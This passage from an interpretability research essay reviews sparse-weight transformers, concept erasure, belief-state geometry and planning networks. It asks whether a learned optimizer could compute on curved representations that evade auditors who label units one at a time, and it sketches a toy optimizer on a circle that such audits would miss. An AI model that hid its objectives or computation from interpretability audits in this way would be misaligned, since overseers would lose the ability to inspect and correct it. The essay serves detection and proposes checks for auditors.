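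Most of the nine units were near 1 or −1 for some rearrangements and zero for others. One was positive for even rearrangements and negative for odd ones. In this case the penalty seems to have produced units with fairly clear meanings, although Liu and colleagues did not compare them with the units of an unpenalised network.

A third experiment had the opposite result. Liu and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer a hidden number w from one example, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, and then multiply a new number by w. After training with the wiring penalty, no single unit in the layer they examined determined w, but pairs of units together contained information about it in a nonlinear form. Earlier work had found that transformers trained on this kind of task encode w linearly. Liu and colleagues showed the nonlinear relationship only in plots and didn't intervene on the pairs, but the experiment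 is a direct example of sparse wiring that leaves a variable spread over several units.

### Scores for single units can miss the change

Penalising weight differences between neighbouring units can change how units work together while barely changing how close each one is to having a single meaning. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) arranged the units of an image classifier on a grid and applied this penalty. The average monosemanticity score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.236 with the penalty and 0.234 without it. But copying the activations of the 16 most active units for a class from one image to another had 2.79 times the effect of copying those of 16 random units, up from 1.68 times without the penalty.

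The score measured how selective each unit was for one of 100 image classes. A unit that stored the cosine of an object's orientation would get a low score, even if it did so cleanly. Ranka and colleagues didn't look for such units.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, tried to produce single-meaning neurons by routing images so that each group of neurons received only one broad category. They chose 430 promising neurons and had a language model describe the 20 images that activated each one most. The descriptions fitted about 83% of those images. Tang and colleagues argue that these neurons can represent concepts that no single direction captures, but they did not test any circle or curve.

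A score based on a unit's strongest examples could easily be high for a unit that is only part of a circle. A unit equal to cos θ is most active on Monday, so its 20 strongest examples would all be Mondays. It would look like a perfect Monday detector, although it also carries information about the other six days.

### Language models with few connections

The best-developed constraint for language models comes from OpenAI's work on sparse circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited how many activations could be nonzero at many points in the model, usually to one in four. By the accounting above, the limit on weights could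 favour circles and the limit on activations could favour tiles, so it isn't obvious which code such a model would learn.

To see how the models work, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many neurons and channels as they could while keeping the loss low, replacing each removed activation with its average. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training data. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

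Sparser weights also made the residual stream sparser, as measured by kurtosis, which is high when a value is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. A sparse residual stream can still contain a circle if the model seldom uses it. For example, a cosine unit for weekdays would have a kurtosis of only 1.5 if every token named a weekday, but 150 if one token in 100 did.

None of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues analysed in detail contains a circle. The 20 tasks involve things like variable types, brackets and indentation, and none requires cyclic arithmetic, so this is only weak evidence that the models have no circles.

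The circuits do contain graded codes. In the string circuit, one channel is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. In the circuit for nested lists, the size of a single channel's value represents the depth of nesting. An attention head detects opening brackets and averages them over the preceding text, and a later head applies a threshold to decide whether the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and cause the model to close nested lists incorrectly, which it does. Models with ordinary weights and similar ability fail in the same way.

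This channel has a clear meaning, but its exact value matters. The values of other channels grow steadily along the text so that attention can favour recent tokens. Gao and colleagues tested how common such codes are by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. This harmed larger models less, but at a fixed size, sparser weights generally made the circuits harder to reduce to on-off units. The results were noisy, but they suggest that a model with few connections may put more information into each unit's magnitude, and a circle would be one way to do that.

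Gao and colleagues also found concepts spread over several nodes, especially in more complex tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be fundamentally useful, or that much wider models might not need it. The models they trained also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

### Reading one weight at a time

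Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have readable roles. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those tokens. A good rule had to identify most places where the weight mattered without covering the whole text, and keep working on new text.

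Under the strictest version of this test, 15% of the nonzero weights were interpretable in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a second sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description.

One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers. Some of its nine input weights respond to one-digit numbers, and others to two-digit or three-digit numbers. This looks like conversion into readable pieces, though each piece covers a range of lengths. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test whether the model arranges those lengths along a curve.

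The method can miss geometry in two ways. Its rules describe nearby tokens and rarely cover more than two or three of them, so it would probably fail on a weight that helps count all the characters since the last newline. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The four weights that rotate a weekday circle would matter mainly when the text mentions a weekday, so "the token is a weekday" could be an excellent rule for all four, but these rules would not reveal the rotation.

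### What pruning can remove

Pruned circuits can also be misleading. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't fully meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that the result stay the same when researchers swap supposedly equivalent activations or replace irrelevant ones with random values.

A 2026 replication on short English stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it raised a more serious doubt about pruning. Pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit needed about 30 nodes for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for a real task of choosing "he" or "she". Some nodes meant something different after pruning. In another task, many pruned circuits failed whenever two people in a sentence had the same gender, although the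 full model was right 81% of the time.

These results are a problem for the pruning method, but they don't show that sparse training fails. They matter here because pruning on a task with two answers could easily remove one of the two units that represent a circle. Monday and Thursday have cosines of 1.00 and −0.90, so the cosine unit alone is enough to distinguish them. Pruning for that task could delete the sine unit and leave what looks like a simple switch between two days. To find the circle, researchers would have to test all seven days and check the full model as well as the pruned one.

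### Passing a linear test and keeping the information

Concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept such as a person's gender from a model's activations, is the closest measured analogue to a constraint that overlooks geometry. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) counts a concept as erased when no classifier in a particular family can predict it from the activations, so a claim of erasure means little unless it specifies the family.

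LEACE, a popular method for erasing a concept, guarantees that no linear predictor can recover it. It makes the average activation the same for every value of the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction.

LEACE can leave information intact on a circle of months. If the months are numbered from 0 to 11, the six odd months are evenly spaced around the circle, so their average is its centre, and the same is true of the six even months. Because the two averages match, LEACE would remove nothing when used to erase whether a month is odd or even. No linear probe could predict this better than a constant guess, even though the angle always determines it. If researchers used LEACE to erase the month itself, it would delete the whole plane, because the twelve averages differ.

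Measurements on real models also show that nonlinear predictors can recover concepts after linear erasure. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, studied the language model BERT's activations for about 400,000 short biographies. A nonlinear probe could identify the person's gender 99.4% of the time. To reduce this to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, they had to remove all but 150 of the 768 dimensions, whereas linear erasure would have removed only one. Their erasure also lowered accuracy at predicting the person's occupation from 80.0% to 65.5%.

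Information can survive erasure in many forms, including nearly linear ones, so the gap doesn't mean that gender lies on a curve in hundreds of dimensions. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube. After LEACE, the average activations with and without a tube matched across all patients, but they could still differ among patients with the same diagnosis. Chest-tube status remained detectable within these groups. The researchers found similar leaks in all four image models they tested on 85 pairs of facial attributes.

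A linear probe must fail on the data used to fit LEACE, because the method guarantees it. That failure doesn't show whether a linear probe would fail on new data, or whether a nonlinear predictor would fail at all. Similarly, if training directly penalises a poor monosemanticity score, a good score shows that the penalty worked and may show little else.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that nonlinear predictors can still recover concepts that existing methods try to erase. It proposes a method that resists these predictors, but with a tradeoff between resisting them and keeping useful information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares erasure methods that leave equal amounts of linearly readable information, and warns that matching them this way does not guarantee complete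 removal.

Erasure is a limited analogy for training. Researchers usually apply it to fixed activations, so the model can't adapt to it. A network in training could adapt by moving useful information into a form that the constraint doesn't penalise, or by dropping the circle because separate units give a lower loss. Erasure results show that a linear condition can leave nonlinear information behind, but not how often training under a constraint would put it there.

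### The missing experiment

Recent work on curved representations has concentrated on ordinary models. *Spokes, not a Ring*, for example, tests only models with dense weights. Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models, so researchers could look for curves in them now, although the models were trained only on Python code, where weekdays may rarely matter.

Prieto and colleagues trained a small transformer on Wikipedia text to predict which words had appeared so far in a passage. With ordinary weight decay, the months formed a circle in calendar order. A controlled experiment could repeat the training with an orthogonality rule, an activation penalty and a limit on nonzero weights, using several random starts for each and comparing networks with similar losses.

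Researchers could then plot every unit's activation against the month for each network. A surviving circle would appear as a few units whose activations rise and fall in waves over the year, while tiles would appear as units that each respond to one month or a short run of months. The circle might not line up with individual units, so researchers should also search for planes in the whole activation space.

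This task mostly involves reading months in and out, which by the count above takes 24 nonzero weights with separate units and 40 with a circle. A weight limit should therefore favour separate units, though this prediction is rough because the months share the network with thousands of other words. A task that advances the month several times, or adds two variable months, should favour the circle. If training with the weight limit produced the same representation in both tasks, counting weights would be a poor way to predict what training does.

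Line breaking would be a harder test, and probably a more informative one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads compare a character count with a line width by rotating one curve onto another. Most of the sparse models from Gao and colleagues have attention heads with only 16 channels. If such a model had a separate unit for each of 150 counts, a single head could not match every count to its width. The model would have to use coarser ranges, split the counts among at least ten heads, or keep something like a curve. Chaudhari's small line-breaking transformer would be a convenient starting point, but its training text would need to include different line widths.

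Gao and colleagues also train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two in both directions. Researchers could do this with an ordinary model that already has a weekday circle and see what the circle becomes in the sparse model. But the bridges work much like sparse autoencoders, so they might break the circle into tiles themselves. To rule that out, researchers would have to find the same result in a sparse model trained on its own.

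Researchers should use interventions to decide how to describe whatever shape appears. If they can change the month by switching off one unit and switching on another, and the model then calculates correctly, the constraint has produced usable single-meaning units. If the calculation works only when they adjust two or more units together to move around a circle, the circle is still there, even if each unit seems to have a clear label.

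## Whether complex computation could reside in such structures

If a circle remains after a network is trained to have single-meaning units, it is a safety problem only if the network can use it for important computation. The known curves in language models represent simple quantities such as days, dates and character counts. A learned optimizer could go undetected in such a structure only if the network represented plans or objectives on a curve and computed with them in that form.

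### Holding a value and changing it

A point on the weekday circle can represent Monday, but getting from there to the point for Wednesday requires the network's weights. In a transformer, those weights are in the attention heads and MLPs, which take the first point as input and compute the second. The same circle could appear in a network that adds days, counts backwards or just repeats its input.

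A constraint on weights can prevent a computation without changing the geometry of the representation. For example, a network might represent the weekdays as a perfect circle but have too few connections to multiply the coordinates of two points, so it could not use the circle to add two days. A constraint on activations, such as requiring directions to be perpendicular, could still allow both the circle and the weights that rotate it.

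Storage and transformation are harder to separate in recurrent networks, where the shape can change over time. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes a network that received two positions on a circle and had to repeat them in order after a delay. Its activity formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one angle for each position. The torus changed shape as the network recalled the positions, so a snapshot from one moment would miss part of the computation.

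### Beliefs inside a triangle

Researchers have predicted one very intricate shape from theory and then found it in a transformer. It represents what an observer should believe about a hidden Markov process, which emits a token at each step and moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities. The observer sees only the tokens. If η is a row of probabilities for the hidden states and the next token is x, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

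η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state. A process called Mess3 has three states, each of which favours its own token, A, B or C. In one version, seeing an A changes the observer's belief from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). A second A changes it to (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a B changes it to (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

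Three probabilities that add up to 1 specify a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The points for all possible sequences of tokens form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token of this process. They fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane. The map also worked on the 80% of the data left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs between sequences, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not created the pattern.

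A second process had 36 possible beliefs, many of which led to the same next-token prediction. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they joined the activations from all the layers.

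The fractal is an intricate set of values, but it lies in a flat triangle within an ordinary linear subspace, and a linear probe can read each probability. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the transformer has a circuit that updates these probabilities.

### How a transformer updates a belief

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for that circuit in a one-layer transformer. Bayesian updating processes tokens in order, but an attention head looks at all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what it copies from them. The head they studied adds one correction for each token. The token determines the correction's direction, and the correction is smaller for tokens further back.

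In the version of Mess3 above, each step back multiplies the correction by 0.55. Adding the ideal corrections for A followed by B gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), which is close to the exact belief. But after a long run of As, the sum gives the first state a probability of 0.93 instead of the correct 0.82. The MLP then bends the results into nearly the correct shape. Piotrowski and colleagues could predict the attention step in detail, but have not fully described what the MLP does.

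The theory also predicted when one head would fail. If the process changes state often enough, a token's correction should alternate between positive and negative with distance. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot produce this pattern. The one-head network had an incomplete belief geometry and made worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed the problem. The triangle needs only two dimensions, so the first network had room to store the beliefs. This is good experimental evidence that a network can lack the parts to compute something it has room to store.

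### Beliefs in language models

*The Shape of Beliefs* studies something similar in Llama 3.2 1B, without training the model for the task. The prompt is a long list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 of them, the model's predictions for the next number match the distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700 lie along one curve, and those for standard deviations from 20 to 200 lie along another.

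To see how the model updates its predictions, the researchers changed the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean quickly moved to 700. The predicted spread first grew and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. The model was not just averaging the whole list, which would still give a mean of about 392 after 300 new numbers. When a prompt contained several switches, the model adapted faster to the later ones.

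When the mean and the spread both differed from their starting values, adding the shifts along their two curves did not give the model's actual activation. This makes it hard to treat the mean and the spread as separate features, but they could still be one two-dimensional feature.

Steering this model in a straight line distorts its predictions more than steering it along the curve. Halfway along the straight line from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted distribution was much too wide. This shows that the curve matters for turning the belief into a prediction. But the researchers steered the last layer, after the model had updated its belief, so the result doesn't show that the model updates its belief by moving along the curve.

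In these experiments, the researchers knew the correct belief. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for beliefs about unknown variables. Levinson grouped the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder, looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and found 13 candidates.

Separate features can also tile a triangle, so Levinson tested whether the position in the triangle predicted the model's next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed, either near the corners or in the interior, and none of three control groups did. Only one of the five also had strong support from steering, and it seemed to represent whether the text was in the first, second or third person. Its position predicted the next token better than the best single feature near the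 corners, but worse in the interior, where a belief would mix the possibilities.

This evidence is preliminary. The test compares several coordinates with one feature, so a few separate features that each carry some information could also pass it.

### Maps and plans

A planner needs to represent how its options are connected, for example on a map. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned an arbitrary word to each square of a 5 × 5 grid and gave a language model sequences of words from a random walk on the grid. The model's activations for the squares lay on a curved sheet. Steering along one axis of the sheet moved the model's predictions along a column of the grid, and steering along the other axis moved them along a row. A model can therefore build a curved map from a single prompt. But this task only required predicting the next step of a random walk, which doesn't take planning.

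*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) tests when a model trained on spatial navigation has gathered the information it needs. On paths that returned to their start after 4–12 steps, deleting the activations for earlier moves ruined performance in the early layers but had no effect from layer 8 onwards. By then the model had combined the moves into an internal state. The deletion would have had the same effect whether that state was curved or flat.

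*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest case of planning on a geometric representation in a transformer. They trained two-layer transformers to find the shortest path between two points in graphs of up to ten points joined by links. After the first layer, links that were close together in the graph tended to be close in activation space. Distances in activation space correlated at 0.92 with those from a spectral embedding, which uses the slowest waves that fit on the graph as coordinates. If the graph is a ring, those waves are a cosine and a sine, and the links form a circle.

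In the second layer, some heads attend to links at the current point and others to links at the destination. Cohen and colleagues infer that the model repeatedly picks the link from the current point that lies closest to a link at the destination. They wrote an algorithm that does this, and it was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 99.4% for a trained model. The similar scores are weak evidence that the model works this way, because any good method would solve nearly all the same graphs. Cohen and colleagues did not change the positions of the links to see whether the model's choices changed.

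If their account is right, the model compares options and picks the best-scoring one, which is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by search. But the destination comes from the prompt, so the model has not learned a goal of its own.

*REMI* (Wang, Morris et al., 2025) describes a recurrent network that plans on a torus. The network imitates grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Because this pattern repeats in two directions, two angles, or a point on a torus, describe the activity of a group of grid cells. A planning module receives the current activity and the activity at the goal, and produces speeds and directions that bring the current activity closer to the goal activity. After training on goals within one second's travel, it planned routes to goals 10 or 20 seconds away.

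The network that Wang and colleagues trained has a state, a goal and repeated updates, all on a curved surface. But they trained it to reproduce a grid code that they supplied, and they added the planner themselves. Their result shows that planning on a curved surface can work, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

The best-understood planner to emerge from ordinary training uses single readable units instead of circles or curves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) examines a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network has 96 channels, each with one value for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high value means a box or the player will later move in a certain direction from that square. Erasing the memory in those 59 channels reduced the share of puzzles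 solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

The weights between channels extend paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer.

The Sokoban network was not trained to have readable units, but its architecture made them likely. Each channel is a grid with one value for each square of the board, so the network doesn't need to encode position as an angle. A language transformer has no such grid. Even in the Sokoban network, the channel labels describe only the plan, and researchers had to study the weights between channels to find the search algorithm.

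No published experiment seems to show a language model using a curved representation to plan or look several steps ahead. The components in Llama 3.1 70B that count down to a target length come closest, since they compare progress with the target, but they don't choose between plans.

In-context optimization, where a model fits a solution to examples in its prompt, is a separate possibility. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an argument that transformers doing in-context linear regression are mesa-optimizers, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't consider this agentic. Liu and colleagues trained a sparsely wired transformer on a similar task. It inferred a number and stored it in a nonlinear form in pairs of units, but this result doesn't show how the transformer inferred the number.

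### Building an optimizer on a circle

A small optimizer on a circle is easy to construct on paper. Let the state be an angle θ and the target an angle φ. The dot product of their points is cos(φ − θ), which is highest when the two coincide. Rotating the state by a small multiple of sin(φ − θ) moves it towards the target, and

sin(φ − θ) = cos θ sin φ − sin θ cos φ

A network could move a state angle toward a target angle by repeatedly adding a fixed multiple of the sine of the difference between them. Computing that sine takes the same kind of products as addition on a circle. If the state starts at 0°, the target is 90° and the multiple is half a radian, three updates move the state to 29°, 54° and 71°. An auditor could correctly label the units as the cosines and sines of two angles and still not notice that the updates move one angle toward the other.

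This example doesn't need an optimizer, because the network could copy φ. Search is useful when the best answer is not known in advance, and a linear score on a single curve has few peaks to search. It has only one peak on a plain circle, and at most three on a curve made from waves with one, two and three cycles, which requires six dimensions.

Ten weekday circles fit into 20 dimensions and can represent 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) combinations of days. But a linear score for a combination is the sum of ten separate scores, so the network can find the best day on each circle independently. Finding the best combination becomes difficult only when the best choice on one circle depends on the choices on the others. The network then needs neurons that combine the circles, and most of the complexity is in those neurons and their weights.

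The argument that a learned optimizer could use curves therefore rests on steps with very different support:

| Step | Closest evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A curve can hold a changing state | Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku and beliefs in Llama 3.2 | Experiments on language models |
| A network can compare that state with a target | Line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Experiment on a language model |
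| It can update the state repeatedly until it reaches a goal | The planner by Wang and colleagues | Experiment on a network with a designed planner |
| Ordinary training can produce search on a curve | The shortest-path model by Cohen and colleagues | Correlations in a small transformer |
| The search can serve an objective that the network learned | No known case on a curve | Conjecture |
| Inspecting units one at a time would miss it | Count features that do not reveal the subtraction | Experiment for subtraction, conjecture for search |

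Even if each ingredient is possible on its own, training may not combine them. A network would learn the combination only if it lowered the loss more than simpler methods did.

### Reasons to doubt it

The known curves in language models track quantities, and none represents an objective the model pursues. This is only moderate evidence about what models contain, because researchers have mostly studied concepts whose values they can easily label. Wurgaft and colleagues say that refusal, sycophancy and persuasion still need testing, and suggest that curves may not be the right description for these concepts.

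Most of the curves lie in a few dimensions, and researchers found them with linear tools. The same tools could find a plan on a similar curve if someone knew which variable to look for. But finding these curves is little evidence that linear tools would find other kinds of codes, and they missed the onion codes in small recurrent networks. Shai and colleagues expect the beliefs needed for natural language to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress them. Nobody knows what the compressed form would look like.

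A stronger argument is that activations change only when weights act on them, so a search on a curve must depend on particular weights. Researchers have identified such weights in small networks. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend paths in the Sokoban network by 1.4, and the network, which had been trained on 10 × 10 boards, could then solve a 40 × 40 level.

Repeating an update is also harder in a transformer than in a recurrent network. A recurrent network can use the same weights each time, but a transformer has different weights in each layer and a fixed number of layers. It would have to learn a separate copy of the update in several layers or spread the search across the tokens it writes. A limit on nonzero weights would make it harder to learn these repeated copies, even if the limit favoured the circle itself.

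Because of how transformers work, a search would leave traces in the weights, but auditors might not recognise those traces. Even in the sparse language models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, most of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. It is still unknown whether anyone could read the traces in a large model.

### What an auditor would have to check

An auditor with a clear label for every unit would still have to study how the units act together. Levinson's test is a reasonable start, but the comparison should include combinations of separate features as well as the best single feature. The auditor should also search for subspaces across several layers at once, because examining one layer at a time would have missed the 36 beliefs in the second transformer that Shai and colleagues trained.

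After finding a curve, the auditor should move the activation along it partway through the calculation and check whether later results change as predicted. Comparing these results with those from moving the activation the same distance in a straight line and in random directions would show whether the curve matters. Wurgaft and colleagues changed the model's outputs directly and say that control over intermediate variables remains to be tested.

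To test a suspected optimizer further, the auditor should push the state away from its goal and check whether later steps bring it back. A memory that restores damaged values would also bring it back, so the auditor should also change the goal while leaving the state alone. An optimizer should then move the state toward the new goal, and disabling the heads or neurons that seem to move the state should stop this movement.

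Flexible nonlinear maps can make even a random network appear to run a chosen algorithm. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest fitting curves only to naturally occurring activations, which should rule out some of these false matches. An auditor could check whether false matches remain by applying the same procedure to an untrained network.

The hardest part would be knowing where to look. Wurgaft and colleagues could draw their curves because they already knew the order of the days, letters and ages. They have no unsupervised method for finding the curve of an unknown concept. An auditor looking for an objective that nobody expected a model to learn would have no such labels.
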